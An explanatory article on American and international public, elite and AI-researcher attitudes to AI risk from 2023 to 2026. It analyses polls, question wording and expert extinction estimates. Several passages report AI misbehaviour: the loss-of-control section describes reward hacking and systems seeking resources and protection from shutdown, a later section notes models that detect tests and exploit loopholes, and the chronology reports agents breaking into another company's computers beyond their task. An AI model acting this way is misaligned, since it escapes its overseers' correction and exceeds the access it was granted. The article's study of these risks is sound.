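# Public and Elite Attitudes to AI Risk During a Competitive Race

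## AI risk, the public and the people who decide

Public and elite attitudes to AI risk are the beliefs that ordinary people and those with power over the technology hold about the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Opinion researchers study what people fear and how much they care, while political scientists study whether these attitudes change what companies and governments do.

The AI discussed here is mostly general-purpose AI, meaning systems such as ChatGPT that can write, program and answer questions across many fields. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an evidence review that over 100 experts helped to write, estimates that almost a billion people use such systems. A small group of companies, called frontier developers, trains the most capable ones. The group includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. The heads of several of these companies have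 publicly warned that the technology could end in catastrophe, while their companies continued to build it.

### What people mean by "AI risk"

A truck driver in Minnesota and a schoolteacher in Utah both told the Associated Press that AI worried them, in remarks the Los Angeles Times carried in *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*. He was thinking of self-driving trucks on the interstate and the loss of his own job, while she was thinking of children. A pollster could record both of them as "concerned about AI". Six dangers come up most often in public argument, and they differ in who or what does the harm.

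AI can cause job loss even when it works as advertised and nobody misuses it, because employers who buy it then need fewer people. Economists disagree about how many jobs will be lost. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no effect on overall employment up to the end of 2025, but some signs of falling demand for early-career workers in occupations exposed to AI, such as writing.

Data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI, cause more local problems, mainly because they use so much electricity. Weigel reported in *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* (2025) that several Democratic candidates in the November 2025 US elections campaigned to make companies pay more for that energy. Residents can oppose a nearby data centre while dismissing the idea that AI could cause human extinction.

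Misuse means that a person uses an AI system to harm others. Criminals already use AI for scams, fraud, blackmail and fake intimate images, and state-linked groups use it in cyberattacks. Biological weapons are a more serious fear. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons.

In a loss of control, AI systems act against human intentions and people can no longer correct or stop them. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes how this could happen even if the systems are neither malicious nor conscious. Developers train a system by rewarding results, and capable systems often find unintended ways to earn the reward. The reward also depends only on what the system does, so it can't distinguish between the many different goals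 that can produce the same good behaviour in training. The difference may show only after release. Whatever the system's goal, extra resources and protection from shutdown would help the system reach it.

The argument is strongest for superintelligence, which does not yet exist and would far exceed the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Rendall and colleagues themselves treat the outcome as uncertain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged that AI systems at the time lacked the capabilities to cause a loss of control, but its evidence stops before December 2025, so it does not cover the incidents of summer 2026.

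The term existential risk covers both human extinction and a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. An AI system beyond human control might kill everyone, and a pathogen designed with AI's help could in principle do the same. A loss of control could also leave everyone alive but powerless.

Concentrated power is almost the reverse of lost control, because the system does obey people and the danger depends on who they are. Some writers fear that the first state to build superintelligence could dominate all the others, and Rendall and colleagues add that an American monopoly might empower dictators in the United States. Other critics worry about companies. The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) objected to leaving decisions about such systems to "unelected tech leaders".

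Specialists disagree about which danger deserves most attention. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts from many countries chose, from 24 kinds of risk, the three that worried them most for the years to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, then the centralization of power with 23.5% and disinformation with 22.1%. The evidence is uneven too. Harms from fake media and cyberattacks are well documented, but the case for dangers from future systems rests on laboratory studies, modelling and theory. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) lists the long-term effects on employment and education as still emerging.

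All this makes it easy to quote a poll about one danger as if it were about another. Pew Research Center (2025) surveyed 5,023 US adults in June 2025, and 57% rated the risks of AI for society as high or very high. When asked to explain why in their own words, 27% of that group said AI would erode human abilities and connections, for instance by making people lazy. This was the most common answer, and it doesn't fit any of the six kinds of danger very well. Another 18% named the accuracy of information, and 17% named people's ability to control AI. New Space Economy (2025), summarizing the survey, reported 11% for malicious use and 9% for job loss.

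Only about one American adult in ten both rated the risk as high and gave control as the main reason. This probably understates how many people worry about control, since people tend to answer an open question with whatever comes to mind first. When asked directly in the Associated Press poll, about eight in ten US adults said it was highly important that their government keep AI under human control.

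Campaigners have blurred such differences in their own favour. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) supported a warning about extinction with a poll in which 61% of Americans said that AI threatens humanity's future. Respondents could have agreed with that while thinking of mass unemployment. A plainer case is the Future of Life Institute's press release on superintelligence, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026). In a US poll commissioned by the institute, 5% supported the status quo of unregulated development. Its president, Max Tegmark, took this to mean that 95% of Americans do not want a race to superintelligence, but a person can reject unregulated development and still want superintelligence soon, under rules. In the same poll, 64% said that developers should hold off until scientists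 agree that superintelligence is safe, which is much closer to Tegmark's point.

### Framing, salience and elites

Framing means presenting an issue so that some considerations stand out more than others. A town council that wants to close a street to cars can describe the plan as a safe route to school, while its opponents can describe it as a longer drive to work. Both descriptions are true, but residents who hear only one will consider different things when they decide, depending on which one they heard.

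The race frame recurs constantly in AI politics. It presents AI development as a contest that one country or company must win. In December 2025 Leading the Future, a network of political committees that favours the AI industry, ran an advertisement for a congressional candidate in Texas. The advertisement referred to promoting American technology investment in the race to beat China but, as Gold noted in *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (2025), never mentioned AI directly.

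Salience is how much weight a person gives an issue compared with other issues. Someone can tell a pollster that AI is moving too fast and then vote on the price of food. A large majority gives a politician little reason to act if the issue has low salience, so pollsters need to measure salience separately from the size of the majority.

Elites are people with unusual influence over a decision. For AI, they are company leaders, AI researchers, legislators and senior officials. They do not necessarily have good judgement or agree with each other. For example, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed the 2023 statement on extinction, but Meta's leaders did not, as the Center for AI Safety pointed out at the time.

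### The competitive setting

Most of the large developers share a goal, which AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) described as artificial general intelligence (AGI), a stage at which AI would match all human intellectual abilities, and beyond that superintelligence. Developers have announced hundreds of billions of dollars of investment in data centres, and in 2025 Nvidia, which designs many of the chips used in them, became the first company worth $5 trillion. By September 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public, according to BusinessToday's *Machine vs. man*.

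The United States and China lead the field. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to Congress, recommended a government programme to reach AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project. It is much less clear whether China is in the same race. Rendall and colleagues find that its government does not obviously talk or behave, at least in public, as if it were trying to beat the United States to superintelligence.

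Nobody in the AI race has a clear view of the others' progress. Unlike planes and missiles, AI "escapes easy counting", in the words of Rendall and colleagues, and tests of its abilities are imprecise. Developers also have commercial reasons to keep their work secret, so competitors have to guess from released products, public statements and rumour.

Caution is even harder to observe than progress. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* recorded that twelve companies published or updated plans in 2025 for managing the risks of more capable models. Most such measures were voluntary, and a rival cannot tell from a published plan what happens inside the company when a launch date approaches. Even developers do not fully know their own products. Models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so a dangerous ability can go unnoticed before release.

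Late in 2026 there were some attempts to make AI development more visible. *AI #196*, an issue of the newsletter thezvi, reports that OpenAI published figures on how its models' perplexity had changed over time and called on other developers to do the same. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better. *AI #197*, from the same newsletter, reports that OpenAI had also agreed to at least some form of embedded evaluators, who are outside examiners working inside the company. Developers probably did not already share a measure of one another's progress, since OpenAI would then have had little reason to ask others to publish their figures.

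### Chronology, 2023 to 2026

- 22 March 2023: The Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit organisation, published its letter calling on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio were among those who signed, as The Decoder reported, and Silicon Valley did not heed the call, as Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI "superintelligence"* (2025) recalled.

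- 30 May 2023: The Center for AI Safety, another US non-profit, released a statement of a single sentence, which ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Its signatories included Bengio, his fellow researcher Geoffrey Hinton, and the heads of OpenAI (Sam Altman), Google DeepMind (Demis Hassabis) and Anthropic (Dario Amodei).

- 22 October 2025: The Future of Life Institute released a statement calling for a ban on the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable, and strong public support. AFP counted more than 700 scientists, political figures and celebrities among the first signatories, from Hinton to Prince Harry and Donald Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon.

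- Summer 2026: OpenAI disclosed that AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little human supervision, had broken into the computers of another AI company, Hugging Face, in the course of a task that did not call for it. Anthropic disclosed similar behaviour by its own models.

- September 2026: An Anthropic researcher resigned and accused the leading developers of "gambling with our lives", as Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) reported. Over the weekend of 12 and 13 September Amodei published an essay calling for a slower pace of development, and Altman and Musk, the head of xAI, endorsed it.

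- 3 November 2026: Democrats won the US midterm elections decisively, as Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler reported in *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn't stop winning*, and two rival funding networks, one for stricter AI rules and one for lighter ones, both claimed successes, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Voters also approved most of the local ballot measures to restrict data centres, 21 of them in Ohio, as the Cato Institute noted in *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI*.

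## How worried the public is and how much weight it gives the worry

Most American adults tell pollsters that AI is developing too fast, but few rank it among the issues that matter most to them. Pollsters measured this worry many times in 2026 but measured its political importance much less often, so the evidence about how much it affects people's votes is far weaker than the evidence about what they fear.

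### The main surveys of 2026

The Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research (AP-NORC) interviewed 2,140 US adults, online and by telephone, from 24 to 28 September 2026. It used a probability-based panel, whose members the pollster picks at random instead of accepting volunteers. 64% said AI was developing too fast, 8% said too slowly, and about a quarter said the pace was about right (Labow 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). The overall figures have a margin of sampling error of plus or minus 2.9 percentage points.

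Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 adults between 17 and 23 February for *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), and 63% said AI was advancing too quickly. When asked about the next 20 years, 40% expected AI to have a negative effect on society, 16% expected a positive effect, and 31% expected equal amounts of both.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania surveyed about 1,300 adults in February and March and again in June and July, and 1,241 answered both times. According to its *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 42% expected AI's impact on the United States over ten years to be negative in the first survey and 39% in the second, a difference small enough to be chance. The share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI went from 65% to 68%, also not a clear change.

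Bentley University and Gallup have asked since 2023 whether AI does more harm than good. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 39% chose harm, up from 31% in 2025. The rise reversed two years of improving attitudes and returned the share to about its 2023 level of 40%.

For *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Quinnipiac University Poll telephoned 1,397 adults from 19 to 23 March, using live interviewers and randomly dialled numbers. It found that 80% said they were very or somewhat concerned about AI, while 35% said they were very or somewhat excited. It also found that 55% expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, up from 44% in April 2025.

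Gallup found that 39% of Americans think AI does more harm than good, while Quinnipiac found 55%. The gap is a wording effect, meaning a difference in answers that comes from how the question is put. Gallup let people say that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, and 52% did, while Quinnipiac let them choose only more harm or more good. Both pollsters recorded a rise of about ten points in the share who see more harm in roughly a year.

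The word "concerned" has the same problem. A week after Quinnipiac finished its interviews, YouGov (2026) gave 1,099 adult citizens a list of feelings about advances in AI and let them tick as many as they liked. Only 47% ticked "concerned". People who would tell an interviewer they are somewhat concerned may not tick that word when the list also includes "cautious" (54%) and "skeptical" (38%).

### Why "too fast" ranges from 59% to 71%

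In a January Fox News poll, 59% of registered voters thought AI was moving too quickly (Draeger, *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). By May, the figure was 71% in the Economist/YouGov poll (Tech Newsday, *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds*, 2026). If opinion is the same, two polls of a thousand people each will usually differ by no more than four or five points, so sampling error alone doesn't explain a twelve-point gap.

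The results were 59% in January, 63% in February, 71% in May and 64% in late September. Timing could explain part of the difference, since opinion was souring. But if people had simply become more worried each month, the September result should have been the highest. Between May and late September, OpenAI and Anthropic also made their disclosures about rogue agents, and Amodei called for a slower pace.

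The pollsters also interviewed different groups. Fox News (2026) says it sampled registered voters at random, while Pew and AP-NORC surveyed all adults. Registered voters are older on average, and older Americans tend to be less negative about AI, which would lower the Fox figure a little. YouGov interviews volunteers from its online panel, which may also affect its results, but it is hard to say in which direction.

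The answer options probably matter more. Pew Research Center let people say they were not sure, and 16% did. Only 19% of its respondents called the pace about right, compared with 27% for AP-NORC and 33% for Fox News. Some people without a view seem to choose the middle answer when they aren't offered an unsure option. Excluding Pew's unsure respondents raises the share who said "too quickly" from 63% to 75%, higher than in any of the other polls. The near-identical headline figures from Pew and AP-NORC may therefore be partly a coincidence.

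Removing the middle answer altogether has a larger effect. A month before its January poll, Fox News made voters choose between developing AI carefully and advancing rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reported that 8 in 10 chose careful development. Quinnipiac's 51% does not belong in this comparison because it measures how many respondents said AI was moving faster than they had expected, and people pleased by the pace could say the same.

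To separate these causes properly, someone would have to give different wordings to random halves of one sample. Until then, a claim about American adults can't be much more precise than "six or seven in ten". The share who said AI was moving too slowly varied less, from 2% to 8% across the Fox News, Pew and AP-NORC polls.

### Which dangers worry people

An ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll of 2,545 adults from 9 to 13 October 2026 asked about dangers from AI one at a time. The Pulse of NH reported the results in *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. Hacking of secure computer systems ranked highest, with 73% calling it a high risk, followed by the loss of many jobs (65%), people losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI (62%), greater economic inequality (54%) and human extinction (33%).

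One in three is a large share of people to see a high risk of extinction, but other polls report very different numbers for what sounds like the same belief. In The Argument's poll, discussed below, 27% of voters called extinction from AI likely. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a second release with the same title as the first, found that 73% were concerned about a potential threat to human survival. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) described a Politico poll in which most Americans accepted that AI could destroy humanity.

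These results are compatible. Someone who thinks there is a 5% chance of extinction can be concerned about it and agree that it could happen, but still deny that it is likely. So it would be a mistake to quote the 73% as the share who expect a catastrophe. Quinnipiac analyst Brian O'Neill added that Americans were much more worried about people using AI to harm others.

Annenberg's survey asked about AI's impact on thirteen areas of life across two waves, and the answers were mostly pessimistic. Expectations were worst for personal privacy and data security, where 69% expected a negative impact and 6% a positive one. Children's safety online (61% negative) and jobs (58%) were close behind. The exception was medical research, where 57% expected AI to help and 16% expected it to do harm.

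Even within medicine, people's comfort with AI depends on the task. In a June Pew survey of more than 3,400 adults, a solid majority were comfortable with AI scheduling appointments, according to CBS News' *Americans wary of AI in healthcare for diagnoses and insurance claims*. More than half would accept AI analysing scans under professional supervision. But 41% did not want it to make a diagnosis alone, and almost half did not want it to decide on insurance claims.

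Most respondents in three polls expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. Gallup found that 79% expected fewer US jobs over ten years, while Quinnipiac found 70% and CBS News (2026) 65% on broadly similar questions without that time limit. Few expected more jobs, though the share varied with the question format, from 7% in Quinnipiac's poll to 18% in CBS's.

Opinion about data centres has moved fastest. Opposition to new ones in the respondent's area rose from 49% in the first Annenberg wave to 61% four months later, although the same people's view of AI's overall impact hardly changed. By October, 72% of adults in the ABC poll opposed one in their community. When Quinnipiac asked opponents for their reasons, 72% named electricity costs and 64% named water use. In a Politico poll that Draeger describes, 37% supported a local data centre, but 23% did if it would add $5 a month to their energy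 bill.

### Age and experience with AI

Young Americans use AI more than older Americans and are more pessimistic about its effects. In Pew's survey, 48% of adults under 30 predicted a negative effect on society, compared with 37% of those aged 50 and over. In Gallup's surveys, the share of 18- to 29-year-olds who said that AI did more harm than good rose from 27% in 2024 to 47% in 2026. The share of this group with no trust at all in businesses to use AI responsibly rose from 29% to 41% in one year.

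The obvious explanation is that young people are starting their careers just as employers adopt AI, but the polls only partly support it. In Quinnipiac's poll, 81% of the youngest generation expected fewer job opportunities, compared with 66% of baby boomers. In Gallup's, young people had become much more pessimistic about jobs but were still less pessimistic than people aged 45 to 59, at 75% compared with 84%. Quinnipiac also found little age gap in general concern about AI, with 78% of the youngest generation and 82% of baby boomers at least somewhat concerned.

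People who use AI often are more hopeful about it than people who don't, even though young people use it heavily and are pessimistic. In the second wave of Annenberg's survey, 54% of respondents who had not used AI in the past month expected it to have a negative impact on the country, compared with 40% of light users and 29% of heavy users.

Answers to Annenberg's separate questions suggest that familiarity with AI does not reduce fear of it. Almost the same share of non-users, light users and heavy users expected harm to jobs (58%, 59% and 57%) and to privacy (68%, 69% and 69%). But in the first wave, 72% of heavy users expected AI to help medical research, compared with 31% of non-users. Heavy users therefore seem to see much the same dangers to jobs and privacy, but weigh them against greater expected benefits.

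In Chapman University's survey of fears, 46% of people who used AI at least weekly feared that it would harm the political process, compared with 55% of those who never used it, according to Gazzetta's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους*, a Greek news report on the results. None of these surveys shows whether using AI changes people's minds or whether people who dislike it stay away. In Quinnipiac's poll, half of those who said they knew a great deal about AI were very concerned, compared with 31% of those who said they knew hardly anything.

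### Is AI a partisan issue?

Researchers often say that the demand for AI regulation isn't partisan. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) reported, from the first wave of its survey, that majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans all thought the government had done too little. Annenberg analyst Shawn Patterson Jr. concluded that "the demand for regulation is not a partisan issue".

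A survey at the University of Wisconsin-Madison supports a stronger version of the claim. Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, asked 2,519 adults in October 2025 how risky AI would be for society. Democrats and Republicans gave almost identical answers. AP-NORC's results a year later were quite different, with 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans saying that AI was developing too fast. The gap between the parties varies a great deal with the question:

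| Question | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is risky for society, top two of five answers (Eom and colleagues, October 2025) | 49% | 47% | 2 |
| AI's impact on the US will be negative (Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July 2026) | 41% | 36% | 5 |
| Very or somewhat concerned (Quinnipiac University Poll, March 2026) | 89% | 78% | 11 |
| High risk of human extinction (The Pulse of NH, October 2026) | 40% | 24% | 16 |
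| Very concerned (Quinnipiac University Poll, March 2026) | 49% | 28% | 21 |
| AI is developing too fast (Labow, September 2026) | 76% | 54% | 22 |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI (Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July 2026) | 80% | 58% | 22 |
| High risk of more economic inequality (The Pulse of NH, October 2026) | 66% | 36% | 30 |

Patterson's claim is right if it means that most people in both parties are on the same side, but party still makes a difference. In the two Quinnipiac rows, which come from the same question, much of that difference seems to be in intensity. Most Republicans are concerned, but they are less likely than Democrats to be very concerned. The gap is widest on inequality, as expected for an issue that divided the parties long before AI did.

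The table's rise from a 2-point gap in October 2025 to a 22-point gap in September 2026 is not reliable evidence of growing division, because the questions differ. Annenberg asked two of them twice in 2026, and neither gap changed much. The gap on AI's impact on the country went from 7 points to 5, and the gap on regulation went from 24 to 22.

Views of who should handle AI are more clearly partisan. In 2024, under a Democratic president, 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats told Pew that they had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. By 2026, with Trump in office, the figures were 61% of Republicans and 74% of Democrats. Annenberg also asked whether Kamala Harris would have done a better job than Trump in eight policy areas. On AI regulation, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans said she would. That 65-point gap was the smallest of the eight, which reflects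 how polarized American politics is more than any agreement on AI.

### How few people rank AI highly

The best evidence on how much weight the public gives its worry about AI comes from The Argument, an American magazine that polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27% of these voters said AI was likely to cause human extinction and 6% listed AI as one of their top two issues. 25% said extinction was likely but did not list AI as a top issue.

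Going by the three figures, voters who expected AI to end humanity were hardly more likely to make it a top issue than voters who didn't. Of every 100 voters, 27 thought extinction likely and 25 of those did not rank AI highly, which leaves 2 who did, or about 7% of the 27. The other 4 voters who ranked AI highly must come from the 73 who did not think extinction likely, and they make up between 5% and 6% of that group.

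This estimate is rough because the figures are rounded. The 27% could be anything from 26.5% to 27.5%, and the other figures are equally imprecise. At one extreme, about 11% of believers and 3% of everyone else ranked AI highly, which would be a real difference. At the other, believers ranked it highly less often than everyone else did. In every case, though, at least about 89% of believers left AI out of their top two.

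The title of Jain's piece overstates what the poll found. Respondents could list only two issues, so a voter with a sick parent and a rent increase may have left out AI despite caring about it. For a politician who wants to know what will decide votes, however, a third-place issue may not matter enough.

Survey results look very different when people don't have to rank their concerns. In Chapman's April survey of 1,221 adults, the fear that AI would harm the political process came third among the fears listed, at 52%, behind corrupt officials (61%) and a new world war (58%). AI's effect on the economy came seventh. But respondents could report as many fears as they liked. Similarly, the eight in ten adults who told AP-NORC that keeping AI under human control was highly important did not have to choose it over anything else.

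### Why belief and priority come apart

Jain's own explanation, which he argued with his colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs, is that the danger stays theoretical as long as voters do not see AI's impact in their own lives. Other surveys fit this well. In the Wisconsin survey, 49% put AI in the top two categories of risk for society, but only 24% did so for themselves. Quinnipiac found that 70% of adults expected fewer job opportunities for people, while 30% of workers were concerned that AI might make their own jobs obsolete.

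The rise in opposition to data centres is consistent with this, since data centres affect people directly through nearby construction and electricity bills. So is another result from The Argument, which found that voters opposed a ban on automation in most industries but did not oppose one in software engineering and manufacturing, which the magazine describes as the two already most exposed to AI.

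If voters give AI little weight because its harms seem distant, that weight could rise suddenly once the harms arrive. Jain compares AI to abortion, where polls did not show how much the Supreme Court's reversal of *Roe v. Wade* would hurt Republicans until it happened. This is a single analogy, which the events of summer 2026 partly test. AP-NORC's figure of 64% in late September was no higher than Pew's February result would have suggested, so the disclosures about rogue agents did not obviously increase worry. But AP-NORC's figure doesn't measure how much weight people give that worry. The Argument interviewed its voters before the disclosures, and the weight they give to AI may have changed since.

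Helplessness could have the same effect as distance. The Minnesota truck driver who feared for his job told the Associated Press, in remarks carried by the Los Angeles Times, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it". Many people also trust neither party on AI. In September 39% told AP-NORC that neither party could be trusted to do a good job on it, and in the October ABC poll about half trusted neither. NBC News found similar distrust among registered voters in March, according to The Washington Times (2026). Voters who see no difference between the candidates on AI might reasonably leave it out of their top two issues.

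Still, about two-thirds of Americans say the government has done too little about AI, which suggests they think it could do more. Their despair is probably about politicians rather than AI policy. A pollster could test this by checking whether people who trust neither party rank AI lower as an issue than people who trust one.

People may also be only weakly committed to their answers. Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) argue in *Beyond Killer Robots* that people who know a technology only indirectly judge it by shortcuts, such as their experience of chatbots. Nobody has experienced extinction, so an answer about it might be a passing impression that the same person would not repeat a month later.

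Annenberg interviewed the same people more than once, so its data can be used to measure how stable their opinions were. The correlation between earlier and later answers about AI's expected impact on the country was 0.64. A correlation of 1 would mean that everyone kept the same position relative to the others, and 0 would mean that earlier answers did not help predict later ones. The correlation for how often people had used AI in the past month was almost the same, at 0.66. That question asks for a simple report of behaviour, though the behaviour itself may have changed between interviews. Opinions about AI in general are therefore fairly stable. Annenberg did not ask about extinction, and answers to that question could be much less stable.

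The last possibility is that fewer people believe in extinction than the poll implies. Survey researchers have long known that some respondents agree with whatever a question states, especially if they have no firm view. The Wisconsin survey hints at how large this effect might be. About 70% agreed that using AI in science and technology would have harmful unintended outcomes and 52% that it would have valuable ones, so at least one person in five agreed with both.

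That is consistent, since a technology can do both. A harder test is a pair of statements that cannot both be true. In the same survey, 45% agreed that AI would make life better for the average person and 35% agreed that it would make life worse. These figures total 80%, so possibly nobody agreed with both. Automatic agreement is therefore a reason to treat the 27% as a rough upper estimate of firm belief, but there is no evidence that it accounts for most of the 27%. To the extent that it does, there is less of a puzzle, because people who never really expected extinction have no reason to base their vote on it.

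Of the four explanations, distance has the most evidence behind it. The others are plausible, and they could all be true of different voters.

### Other countries, including China

Cross-national surveys have mostly measured what people want done about AI. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in December 2025, with at least 2,000 in each of Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents rated their agreement that AI requires regulation on a seven-point scale. Support was strong in all seven countries, highest in China, the UK and the US, and lowest in India and South Africa.

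People tend to agree automatically with a question of that form. The researchers' main experiment avoids this problem by using a conjoint design, in which people choose between two invented proposals whose features vary at random. One proposal might promote innovation through national rules that companies set for themselves, and the other might put safety first through an international agreement between governments. Because the features vary at random, the researchers can work out how much each one changes the chance that people choose a proposal.

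Putting safety ahead of innovation raised that chance by 12 percentage points, from roughly 44% to 56%. This was about four times the effect of choosing government over company authority, or international over national rules. The preference for safety was strongest in the UK, Germany and the US, and weaker in India. In China the result also favored safety but fell just short of statistical significance, so the data are consistent with either a small preference for safety or none.

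China and the United States were also the two countries whose citizens did not favour international rules. Chinese respondents preferred national ones, and Americans had no clear preference. People in the countries that lead in AI seem less keen to share authority over it, although two countries are weak evidence of a pattern.

The experiment offers some support for the idea that people care less about AI safety when AI's effects seem distant. Across the seven countries, people who expected AI to affect them personally had a stronger preference for safety. But participants were choosing between two proposals about AI, so the experiment doesn't show how either would fare against health care or the cost of living.

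People who worry about AI do not always want restraint. In January 2026, Jungherr and colleagues asked 9,000 people in China, Taiwan, the United States and six European countries about six military uses of AI. In every country, support was lowest for machines that use lethal force with no human control. The researchers had expected people who saw more risk in AI to be less supportive of military AI overall, but they were more supportive. The researchers suggest that some people see military AI as a necessity in a dangerous world. If so, the same fear could lead some voters to want a pause and others to want a stronger army.

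Lundgren and Tallberg also compared elite respondents with everyone else. They defined the elite as people with high education, a high income and a managerial or professional job, which is a much wider group than the people who make decisions about AI. Elite respondents also favoured safety over innovation, but less strongly than others did.

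## What researchers and policymakers think

In surveys of AI researchers, the median estimate of the chance that AI leads to human extinction or something comparable is usually 5% or 10%. There is much less evidence about the views of the legislators and officials who would have to act on such a warning, and much of it consists of votes and public statements.

### How likely researchers think a catastrophe is

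AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) describes the third survey, which 2,778 people answered in autumn 2023. All had published in the previous year at one of six leading AI conferences and journals. Each respondent was randomly assigned one of three versions of the survey's main question about extinction.

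| What respondents gave a probability for | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI causes the same outcome | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances cause the same outcome within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The median is the middle answer, so at least half of those who saw the first version gave 5% or less. The mean is three times as high because a minority gave very large numbers.

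The people asked the question in the second row gave higher answers, even though extinction from losing control of AI can't be more likely than extinction from AI in general, which includes it. A three-point gap in the mean would rarely arise by chance between random groups of this size, and a similar gap had appeared in 2022. Naming a mechanism probably made extinction easier to imagine.

AI Impacts ran the fourth survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the results, the median answer to the first version rose from 5% to 10% and the mean from 16.2% to 18.3%. Across all three versions, 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance and 26% gave at least a 25% chance.

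The doubled median exaggerates the change. Respondents favor round numbers such as 5% and 10%, so the median can jump from one to the other as soon as more than half of them answer 10% or more. In 2023, between 41% and 51% already did, depending on the version. The mean, which is less prone to such jumps, rose by about two percentage points.

In 2023, 68% of these researchers thought that machines able to outperform people at every task would more likely be good for humanity than bad. But almost half of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, and more than half of the pessimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good one.

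Researchers also disagree about how fast AI should progress. In the 2024 survey, 34% said that faster progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic for humanity, 34% said slower progress and 29% chose the current speed. The share who chose "much slower" rose from 5% to 9% in a year. They agreed far more about safety research, which 72% wanted society to prioritize more.

All these answers predate the incidents of summer 2026. The news outlet Cybernews polled 103 researchers in early October 2026, and almost four in ten wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of researchers favoured slowing or stopping, probably in the same poll. These results could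 mean opinion has moved since 2024, but the questions were different, and with 103 respondents the sampling error alone is around ten points. Almost half of the researchers Cybernews polled still expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run.

### Who replies, and how the question shapes the answer

About 15% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted in 2023 took part in its survey, and about 10% did in 2024. Low response rates don't matter much if respondents and non-respondents hold similar views, but researchers who worry about extinction may be more willing to answer a survey about it.

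Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, answers this objection in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The 2023 invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. About 95% of those who answered any questions finished the survey, which means few people quit when the questions turned to extinction. Her best evidence is that the median estimate was also 5% among respondents who had thought little or not at all about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, and who therefore had no special reason to take part.

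This makes it very unlikely that the 2023 median was high because worried researchers were more likely to reply. But the check doesn't cover the 2024 survey, in which the response rate fell by a third and the median rose. Non-response could also have lowered the 2023 estimates, because researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were less likely than average to reply and gave higher risk estimates when they did.

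AI Impacts thinks its 2024 sample has too few people from frontier developers, because these companies now publish less at the conferences it drew the sample from. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports estimates of at least 10% and about 50% from current and former company staff, but the interviewers found these people through their own contacts.

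*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) shows how much self-selection can matter. Kestin and Soares asked people at a Harvard talk about Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* a version of AI Impacts' first question. Among the 89 people who completed surveys before and after the talk, the median answer beforehand was about 50%, ten times the researchers' median in 2023. The wording may explain some of the difference, since Kestin and Soares told people to assume that AI companies would continue largely unimpeded, but most of it is probably due to who chose to attend.

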